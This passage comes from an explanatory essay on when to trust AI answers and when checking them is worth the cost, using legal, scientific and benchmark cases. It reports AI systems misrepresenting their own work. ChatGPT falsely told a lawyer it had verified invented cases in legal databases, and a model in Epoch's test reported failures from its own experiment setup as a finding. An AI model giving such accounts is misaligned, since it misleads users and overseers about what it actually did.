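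The evidence on cancer was weaker. Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron compared 100 patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 earlier patients who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Pauling objected to how the clinic ran them. Researchers are still studying intravenous doses, which raise vitamin C in the blood much higher than pills do.

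Pauling's chemistry kept its value because chemists could check what it implied about the shapes of molecules against measurements. His record in chemistry made the vitamin C idea worth testing, but it could not replace the tests, because how a vitamin affects thousands of people with colds is a different kind of question.

Experts can also be wrong within their own field. In early 1953 Pauling proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick quickly saw that he had made some basic chemistry errors.

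### How listeners treat confident people

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In experiments that Paul Price and Eric Stone published in 2004, participants compared two fictional financial advisers, one well calibrated and the other overconfident. They tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser knew more.

That preference can reverse once people learn of an error. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of witnesses in a legal case. People at first found a confident witness more credible than a cautious one, but an error damaged the confident witness's credibility more and could leave that witness less credible than the cautious one. In 2008, Tenney and colleagues found that people choosing between two witnesses to a car accident cared less about confidence or accuracy alone than about whether each witness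 had been sure of the right things. This is sensible for the same reason that each of Ann's errors counts against everything she says.

People don't always penalize overconfidence. In later experiments by Tenney and others, adults were worse at taking calibration into account when they had to do a second task at the same time, and people using a chatbot are often busy with something else. In research from 2019, once people saw how badly overconfident advisers had performed, they thought less of those who had put their confidence into words. But they still thought better of advisers who had shown the same confidence only through their manner than of cautious ones.

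Chatbots seldom say "I am certain". Most of their apparent confidence comes from polished prose, which is closer to a confident manner than to an explicit promise. If users respond to it as they do to a person's manner, they may forgive a confident error that they would have held against a witness. These experiments did not test this directly with chatbots, and users also have to notice an error before they can forgive it.

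### Applying the five tests to a language model

A model can write a fluent defence of nearly any position, so its answers often lack the signs that might expose a weak human expert, such as an unanswered objection or a hesitant reply. Magnus explains that fluency is weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot than in a person because people usually pick up some knowledge of a subject while they learn to talk like its experts, whereas a model can learn to write like a physicist without getting the physics right.

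A layperson can check the parts of an argument that don't require expertise. In 2023 Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that two of those names must be wrong. Magnus thinks this kind of check can only rule answers out, since a plausible answer may still be invented.

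Agreement is easy to get and may provide no evidence that a claim is true. Magnus recounts how two American lawyers submitted a court filing in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not search. Its reply was like a second opinion from a doctor who endorses whatever the first doctor says. Different models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it seems.

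Outside appraisals of models are plentiful because models take the same exams as doctors and lawyers. But a high exam score is narrower evidence about a model than about a person. An examiner can assume a lot about a medical student, including that the student would notice if an X-ray were missing. Models have scored well on X-ray questions without receiving any X-rays.

A model's developer has interests that may affect the model's answers, even though the model earns no fee from a drug company. For instance, training on people's ratings may make a model more popular but also make it sound too sure. Developers also publish test results for their own models, and the difference between 38% and 5% in the cancer research is a good reason to look for results from outside testers as well.

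Track record is the test that suits models best, partly because anyone can look up results such as those of AA-Omniscience. Magnus doubts that such figures help much, since reliability depends on the chatbot, the version, the topic and even the wording of the question. That is a good reason to keep separate records for different versions and types of question, as users can do in their own tallies. Even a figure for one version on one type of question gives users more information than most patients have about their doctor.

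### Where the comparison breaks down

People often test a source on topics they already know. If a guidebook is right about the streets a reader knows, it is probably right about the next street too, because it would be a coincidence if the author's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. Magnus argues that this inference fails with chatbots. ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but often terrible ones about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. Asking about inductive risk first seemed to make the errors more likely, since ChatGPT otherwise replied that it had no information about the thesis.

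Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Human mistakes usually come in clusters at the edge of someone's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Tiredness and distraction also make mistakes more common in predictable ways. People have built safeguards around these patterns, such as counting the instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread more or less at random and come with no admission of ignorance. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

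This overstates the randomness, at least for current models. Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts more errors on facts that appear rarely in training, and models are usually less confident on harder questions, though their confidence doesn't drop enough. The errors follow a pattern, but it doesn't match what people find difficult, as the miscounted Ds showed.

A doctor who gives confident, wrong advice may also have to face the same patient next week, and can lose patients or even a licence. A chatbot faces no such consequences and may not remember the conversation afterwards. One bad answer to one user rarely affects its developer's reputation. Developers could penalise confident errors during training, but such attempts have had mixed results.

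One model also answers a very large number of people. Suppose 1,000 doctors and one model are each wrong on 5% of questions. If the doctors' errors are independent, about 50 of them will be wrong on any given question, and a patient who asks two doctors will hear two wrong answers only 0.25% of the time. If the model always gives the same answer, everyone who asks it a question it gets wrong will hear the same error, and comparing answers will only reassure them. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the doctors' patients are much more likely to discover an error.

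A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so people who compared those answers would have become suspicious. A developer can also correct a known error for every user at once, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor that quickly. Magnus warns that such a correction may fix only the example that attracted attention.

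### Where models are easier to judge than people

Testers can give several models the same thousands of questions and publish the results. Very few human experts have taken such a test, and Tetlock's took about twenty years. A hospital could test a model on 300 old cases in an afternoon, but a patient can't ask a specialist to answer that many before an appointment.

Schneier and Sanders also point out that a machine won't get tired or annoyed, so users can ask it the same question many times in different words and combine the answers. If the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. A doctor would soon lose patience and would remember the earlier answers.

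On some expert work, models may now be more reliable than the people who mark their answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Five models attempted all 50 without human hints, once with web search and once without.

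| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first, Astra appeared to have got several more problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right every time, so anyone who had sided with the experts would have rejected correct answers.

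The marking may slightly favour the models, because answers got a second look when the expert and the model disagreed, but presumably not when they agreed. A mistake they shared could therefore have gone unnoticed. This is unlikely to have happened often with answers this hard to guess, although some experts had used AI to help solve their problems.

Astra still made confident errors. Without web search, it called two solvable problems impossible. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to a human expert. Gemini and GLM applied formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. GLM also got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems and carried the error through the rest. Those mistakes were clustered, a pattern that Schneier and Sanders associate with people.

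Like Pauling's Nobel Prize, this record covers a particular kind of work. The problems had definite answers and needed known techniques. Chandra and colleagues say current models are much worse at choosing which problems are worth solving, or at switching to a simpler one when the first is too hard. They base this on their experience and did not measure it.

### Whether models can represent truth at all

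Some critics think that even a good record is misleading. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, but patients would stop trusting the doctor once they learned this. Quattrociocchi uses "epistemia" to mean mistaking this kind of simulated knowledge for real knowledge, and argues that a model can't detect its own hallucinations because it can't represent truth.

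His evidence includes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but their explanations reflected patterns in language, while the people drew on facts, past events and experience. This is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a report of how a person would have reasoned. The model may still have an internal way of telling true claims from false ones, because its written explanation may not accurately reflect what happens inside the network.

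Researchers have found signals inside models that are related to truth, including internal probabilities that help predict whether an answer is right. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small program to read a model's internal activity as it processed true and false statements. The program classified the statements correctly 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such programs can fail on negated versions of the same statements, so they may have detected something that only tends to accompany truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that altering a model's internal activity could make it treat false statements as true, and vice versa.

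Models can also build an internal picture of something they know only through text. Magnus describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also read about the game's history and Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that any of this might interfere with its moves. This is a reason to expect errors, but Magnus concedes that training on text can produce a representation of more than words.

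So the claim that models can't represent truth at all seems too strong. There is much better support for the weaker claim that the signals are imperfect and often don't reach the wording of the answer. Quattrociocchi also says that a model can't check its output against the world. This is true of a model answering from memory, but the models in the physics test could write and run programs and use the results to correct their work.

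If thousands of the imaginary doctor's diagnoses had turned out to be right, more than other doctors managed with similar patients, it would be foolish to ignore the next one just because the doctor had learned from reports. But that record would be evidence only about the kinds of patients it included. The doctor's lack of experience examining people would still matter a great deal for a rare disease, or for a patient unlike any in the reports.

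## When an unreliable source is worth using, and when a check is worth its cost

Even a source with a good record can be wrong about the question at hand. The economist Gary Smith argues in *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt* (Mind Matters, 2024) that you don't need to ask a language model if you know the answer, and you can't trust its answer if you don't.

Smith had asked ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot some financial questions. All three preferred a one-year loan at 9% interest to a ten-year loan at 1%. ChatGPT calculated that a life insurance policy would return 11,878%, and Gemini calculated that buying a house would return minus 530% in the first year. Today's models are far more capable, but the dilemma still applies to them, as it does to any source that is sometimes wrong, including a medical specialist.

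Smith's own examples suggest that people who don't know an answer can sometimes check one instead of having to trust it. He says his readers will have known immediately that a return of 11,878% was not credible, and they could know this without knowing the real return.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand. If a model suggests 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them in a minute, and the model's reliability no longer matters.

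Research mathematics has the same gap on a larger scale. ChatGPT settled only 9 of the 87 open conjectures in the experiment by Khaitan and colleagues, a success rate far too low for a source that people have to trust. But a computer checked the results, so mathematicians could use the 9 successes without trusting the model, and the failures mostly wasted computing time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about theoretical computer science, where automatic checking in languages such as Lean has greatly reduced the work of validating new results.

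Most tasks have no such automatic check, but the gap can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes 4 hours by hand. A model does it in 5 minutes, a person needs 40 minutes to check the result, and 1 result in 5 is so bad that the person has to redo the task by hand. The expected time is

5 + 40 + (1/5 × 240) = 93 minutes

or 1.55 hours, well under half the original 4. In general, if the work takes H by hand, the model takes m, the check takes k, and the person has to redo a share r of the results, using the model saves time when

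m + k < (1 − r)H

In this example, the model would still save a little time even if the person had to redo 80% of the results. If checking is slow, the model can stop saving time at a much lower redo rate.

| Time to check | Redo 1 in 20 | Redo 1 in 5 | Redo 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 57 minutes | 93 minutes | 165 minutes |
| 2 hours | 137 minutes | 173 minutes | 245 minutes |
| 3 hours | 197 minutes | 233 minutes | 305 minutes |

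The calculation assumes that the check catches every bad result. If it catches 90% of them, about 2 results in 100 will be wrong when the person uses them. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often the person makes mistakes when working alone, which Smith's dilemma leaves out.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Sometimes there is no gap, and then Smith is right; omissions are a common case. Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI-generated drafts. The quality of the students' notes generally held up, but the AI drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had the symptoms. A reviewer has to know what the patient said to find everything missing from a note. The students were in a good position to do this because they had already written their own notes.

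The same problem arises when a model summarises a 200-page contract and the reader is worried that it left out a clause. The reader can only find out by reading the contract. If that takes 4 hours and getting and reading the summary took 5 minutes, the whole job has taken 5 minutes longer than it would have without the model, though the summary might still help the reader notice something they would have missed.

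In experimental science, checking a model's answer can be most of the work. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a biologist who wants to know whether a model has correctly predicted what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in physical fields, checking the model's output means doing the experiment.

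A model can help a laboratory choose what to test even when most of its suggestions fail. Suppose a laboratory can afford to test 10 of 1,000 candidate proteins, and 1% of the candidates work. If it picks at random, it should expect 0.1 successes. If a model can pick 10 that each have a 10% chance of working, the laboratory should expect one success for the same testing cost. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that such choices should consider how plausible an idea is, what it costs to pursue and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

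### A rule for deciding whether to check

So far the person has checked every result, but many answers aren't worth checking. Smith points out that a bad film recommendation may do little harm, whereas bad advice about a loan or a house can do a lot.

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, and L the loss from acting on it if it is. Someone who acts without checking has an expected loss of pL. Now suppose a check costs c, including the value of the time it takes, and catches a share d of errors. Someone who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the claim is wrong and the check misses it, so their expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is cheaper when

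c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of claims of a certain kind are wrong, and a $20 check catches 90% of the errors. If acting on an error would cost $5,000, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $225, so it is worth $20. If an error would cost $50, the check prevents an average loss of only $2.25, so it is better to accept the occasional mistake. The check breaks even when an error would cost about $444.

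The share of errors the check catches matters as much as the other terms. If it caught only 10%, it would save an average of $25 on the $5,000 decision, barely more than it costs.

Useful hedges can change whether a claim is worth checking. Ben, the adviser who flagged 30 of his 100 claims as doubtful, was wrong on 16 of those 30 and on 4 of the other 70. With $50 at stake on each claim, a $20 check prevents an average loss of $24 on a flagged claim but less than $3 on an unflagged one. Ann was wrong just as often but flagged nothing. Checking any of her claims prevents an average loss of $9, which is less than the check costs, so her listener should never check and will have to accept all 20 errors.

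The rule also helps decide when to stop checking. In the $5,000 example, the chance that a claim is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.5% after it passes the first check. A second check at the same price would prevent an average loss of about $24, slightly more than it costs. This holds only if the two checks are independent, so that the second catches 90% of the errors the first one missed.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

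Users rarely know p, and a short tally gives them only a rough idea of it. But they only need to know whether p is above or below c/(dL), the level at which a check is just worth its cost. For the $50 decision that level is 44%. Thirty checks that find no error make an error rate above 10% unlikely, so the user can skip the check. For the $5,000 decision the level is 0.44%, and it would take about 670 checks that find no error to show that p is probably lower. A user who is unsure should therefore keep checking when a lot of money is at stake.

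Irreversible harm is harder to account for. An average loss makes sense for someone who makes hundreds of similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones, but a patient who takes a fatal dose can't recover. One response is to make L very large. At $5 million, a $20 check pays for itself if there is even a 1 in 225,000 chance of error, and no ordinary user could have a record long enough to rule that out. The arithmetic then adds little, and it is simpler to always check before doing something that can't be undone, or to look for a way to make it reversible, such as trying a new procedure on a copy of the data.

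The rule can also go wrong when one person pays for the check and someone else suffers the loss. A clinic saves $20 by skipping a check, but the patient bears the consequences of a mistake. Including the patient's loss in L corrects the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether the clinic was entitled to take that risk on the patient's behalf. Penalties such as court sanctions for invented citations shift some of the loss back to the person who should have checked.

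Some errors go unnoticed. If a lecturer repeats the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, a few students may believe it for years, and none of them will complain. The lecturer will underestimate both how often the model is wrong and how much harm it does. Axios cites research from March 2026 on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. An error that nobody notices has no consequences for the worker, so the worker has no reason to check. An employer could change this by auditing a random sample of the work.

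### Long answers and the claims a decision rests on

A long answer is hard to trust as a whole, even when it comes from a very accurate model. If an answer contains 50 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance that the whole answer is correct, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being true.

Errors in a real answer are often related, since one early mistake can spoil everything that follows from it. The average is still one false claim per answer, but the errors are clustered, so the chance of a completely correct answer is higher than 36%, and the answers that do go wrong tend to contain several errors.

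Checking all 50 claims at 5 minutes each would take more than 4 hours, but a decision seldom depends on all of them. If it depends on three, the chance that all three are true is about 94% before any checking. Checking them would take 15 minutes and, if the checks catch 90% of errors, would raise that chance to over 99%. The reader can leave the other 47 unchecked, as long as they remember not to rely on them later for something else.

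A reader can find the claims that matter by asking, for each one, what they would do differently if it were false. For example, in one of Smith's test questions, a retirement community charges $3,500 a month plus a nonrefundable entry fee of $316,000, and the task is to work out the effective monthly rent. Suppose a woman is choosing between this community and a similar one that charges $6,000 a month with no entry fee. A model's answer is that she will probably stay for 12 years, so the first community will cost her about $5,700 a month and is the better deal.

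| Claim in the answer | What happens if it is false | Check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The first community opened in 1998 | Her choice stays the same | No |
| It charges $3,500 a month | At $4,000, the second community is cheaper | Yes |
| The entry fee is $316,000 | Above $360,000, the second is cheaper | Yes |
| The fee is nonrefundable | A refund would make the first even cheaper | Not for this choice |
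| The second community charges $6,000 a month | Below about $5,700, the second is cheaper | Yes |
| She will stay for 12 years | Below about 10.5 years, the second is cheaper | Yes, before anything else |

She can check the prices in the two contracts and the arithmetic with a calculator. The length of her stay matters most and is the hardest to check. If the model is right about the 12 years, the first community will save her $44,000, but if she leaves or dies after 5 years, it will cost $166,000 more than the second. Paying a financial adviser $300 to review the decision with her would be worthwhile even if the adviser had only a 1 in 500 chance of preventing that loss.

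The table leaves out future rent increases and the return she could earn by investing the $316,000. The model's answer might leave them out too, and a reader who checks only the claims in the answer won't notice. In Smith's test, none of the three models considered how long a person might live in the community, and Gemini concluded that the upfront fee lowered the effective rent to $2,422. It therefore helps to list the facts that could change the decision before reading an answer closely, and then see whether the answer covers them.

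### Checking everything

Many people would prefer a simpler rule of checking everything a model produces. This can catch errors that don't look suspicious. The rule is also easier for an employer to enforce, and it doesn't let a busy person skip a check because today's answer is probably fine.

Checking by stakes shares the first of these advantages, because the reader doesn't have to guess which claims are false. The woman choosing a retirement community may not know which of the model's claims are wrong, but she can work out which ones would change her mind if wrong.

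Checking everything is also a worse use of limited attention than it seems. Someone with an hour for a 50-claim answer can give each claim 72 seconds, or give three important claims 20 minutes each. In 72 seconds they may confirm that a source exists but not that it supports the claim, so they can miss the kind of error that Illingworth now sees most often.

The case for checking everything is strongest when someone has a professional duty to check. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after making a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Suppose looking up a citation takes 5 minutes and costs $20, and an invented one would do $5,000 of damage. If the check catches 90% of errors, it is worthwhile when more than 1 citation in 225 is invented. If a model invents citations more often than that, the lawyer's duty and the cost comparison both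 support looking up every one.

If the model improves to 1 invented citation in 1,000, the $20 check prevents an average loss of only $4.50, so the calculation favours skipping it. The lawyer should still look up every citation, because the client and the court did not agree to the gamble, and the judge and the opposing lawyers will rely on the filing too. If the lawyer doesn't check, each of them has to, so one check can save several others. A fuller estimate of L would include some of this, but a lawyer with a deadline is badly placed to estimate it fairly, which is a good reason to make checking a duty instead of relying on the calculation.

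The duty covers what the lawyer signs, though, not everything the lawyer reads. If the same lawyer asks a chatbot how a chemical plant works in order to follow a client's account, the lawyer only has to check the parts that end up in the filing or affect the advice.

Scientists also seem to be selective about what they check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. Follow-ups are only a rough measure of checking, because a follow-up could be a request for clarification or revision, and the messages don't show what the scientists looked up elsewhere.

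### Where the burden of checking falls now

As models get better at producing work, people spend more of their time deciding whether it is right. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves 7 hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

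The overall benefit can still be large despite these figures. In the example of the 4-hour task, the check takes only about 17% of the time the model saves by producing a first version. The figures are self-reported, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Checking is most burdensome when it requires an experiment. According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation. Across all fields, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu suspects that many of these hypotheses are worth testing, but the survey didn't measure their quality. Google DeepMind's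 *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

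A score of 65% overstates how useful the work is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer has to check the experiment's setup to catch this mistake, because the write-up presents it as a result.

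Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so Epoch couldn't leave the reviewing to them.

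Work that always needs fixing can still save time. In the 4-hour example, producing and checking a result takes 45 minutes, so repairs can take up to 195 minutes before working by hand would have been quicker. Epoch's scores don't include repair time, so we can't tell from them whether its staff would save time by starting from a model's draft. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

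Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The model still gets some charts wrong, but a person who knows the data can often spot a bad chart in seconds and ask for another.

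## Ways to check a claim and what each one catches

Every way of checking a claim misses some errors. Epoch's staff can reject a bad chart in seconds because they know the data, but a glance at a chart won't reveal a mistake in the data behind it. An important claim may therefore need two checks, and the second helps only if it catches errors that the first misses.

Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second check will miss 20% of the errors that got past the first, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors survive both. If the two checks miss exactly the same errors, 20% survive and the second check has achieved nothing. In general,

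share of errors that survive = P(first check misses) × P(second check misses, given that the first did)

Suppose 1,000 claims include 50 false ones, and each of two checks would catch 40 of those on its own. Using both leaves 2 false claims if the checks are independent, but 10 if they have identical blind spots. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. For example, if the second check misses half of the false claims that got past the first, 5 remain.

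Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose checks of one kind can't catch 10% of errors, perhaps because the same false figure appears in every reference book they rely on. If each check misses 20% of all errors, it misses about 11% of the ones it could catch. Two such checks let through 11.1% of all errors, three let through 10.1%, and a hundred still let through 10%. After the first two, adding a different kind of check that catches half of the errors the first kind can't would remove more errors than adding 98 more of the first kind.

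### Tracing a claim to its source

The most widely useful check is to find the source a claim depends on and read the relevant part. The reader needs to know whether the source exists, supports the claim, and applies to the case at hand. Court cases provide many examples of sources that failed one of these tests.

Looking up whether a source exists takes a minute or less. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The Free Law Project, which Hicks writes for, builds free tools that anyone can use to compare AI's legal work with real court records.

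The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He told Robert that he mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But Charlotin tracks only court decisions, so his count leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

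Searching for a cited case can confirm that it exists, but not that it says what the AI answer claims. Charlotin lists fabricated and misrepresented case law separately, and his entry for a Pennsylvania case from May 2026 includes one fabricated authority and two misrepresented ones.

Correcting invented quotations can leave false descriptions of the sources in place. In a Delaware case in January 2026, the lawyer Richard Rollo filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool, and the opposing lawyers pointed out that it contained fictitious citations and invented quotations. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

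The judge, Lori Will, gave an example when she ordered Rollo to explain himself (Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have a personal financial stake in line with the organisations they serve. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. Someone would have had to read the decision to find the error, because a search would only have confirmed that the case exists.

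Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 out of his own pocket. Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Will had already written that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

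Sometimes the check never takes place. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI research led to nonexistent authorities in eight court filings. She mistakenly believed that the AI platform was connected to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked citations itself.

A check also helps only if someone acts on the result. A Quebec man learned from a lawyer that the cases ChatGPT had given him did not exist, but he left them in the arguments he filed. The court ordered him to compensate his ex-wife, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000...* (2026).

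Tools that search a legal database before answering are less likely to invent a case, but they can still misread a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer with a working link to a real case could still count as one.

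Answers to everyday questions have the same weakness. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. In medicine, Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the pages it cited. Both projects tested models that are now old, but they show that a linked page may not support the claim it is cited for.

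Whether an answer is right is a separate question. The New York Times commissioned the start-up Oumi to test AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and published the findings in April 2026. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that Oumi ran 4,326 searches twice. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3.

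Google objected that the questions came from an old benchmark with wrong reference answers and did not resemble what people search for, and that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. A grader that isn't independent of the answering model may share its misconceptions and pass its errors. A bad grader can also fail correct answers, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 91%. Maarten Sap, of Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid" but that outside tests are still crucial.

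Readers can't predict from an accuracy figure like Oumi's what a particular link will show. A summary may be right even if the linked page never mentions the point. It may also be wrong because it repeats a false page, as Google's summary did with the joke about bees. The reader has to look for the specific claim on the page and then judge whether the page is reliable. A second page adds evidence only if its author did not copy the first.

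Judging whether a source applies takes the most knowledge. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule under which filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A decision could pass both tests even if a higher court has since overturned it or it comes from a state whose decisions don't bind the court. Similarly, an accurate summary of a drug trial in young men can still be a poor guide for a woman of 80. Checking whether a source applies may take a few minutes or an afternoon, and sometimes it takes an expert.

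### Recomputing and running

Numbers are often the easiest claims to check, because readers can recompute them without trusting whoever produced them. This check can catch errors by specialists too. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and three colleagues gave a penalty of 2 for a confidence target of 0.75, but the correct penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. A reader with a calculator can find this error in seconds, without knowing anything about machine learning.

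The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives the correct value of 3. The earlier error didn't affect the argument, which doesn't depend on that example. For the same reason, redoing the division can't show whether the argument is sound.

Recomputing catches calculation errors but misses wrong inputs and wrong formulas. The model could correctly divide the entry fee by 144 months and still mislead the woman choosing a retirement community, because she might not stay for 12 years. Taking the figures from the original document, such as the contract, helps because a reader who copies them from the model's answer will also copy any mistakes.

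Computer code can be even easier to check, because the user can run it. If a model has called a function that doesn't exist, the program will usually stop with an error when it reaches that line. Mistakes in the logic are harder to find, since a program can run without errors and still give wrong results. Programmers look for these with tests, which run the code on inputs whose correct output they already know.

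A program can pass many tests and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. A user could test all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 and get the right answer every time, but the program would be wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. Testing either of those years would have revealed the mistake. If the same model writes the tests, the misunderstanding that caused the bug may also lead it to leave out 1900. The user can make the tests more independent by taking the expected results from another source, such as a published calendar, and by choosing cases where a rule changes.

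Running code takes seconds once the tests exist, though writing good tests can take longer than writing the program. Code that deletes or changes files can do damage during testing, so it is safer to run it on a copy of the data.

### Formal proof

A proof covers every case, including those no one thought to test. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

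On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping.

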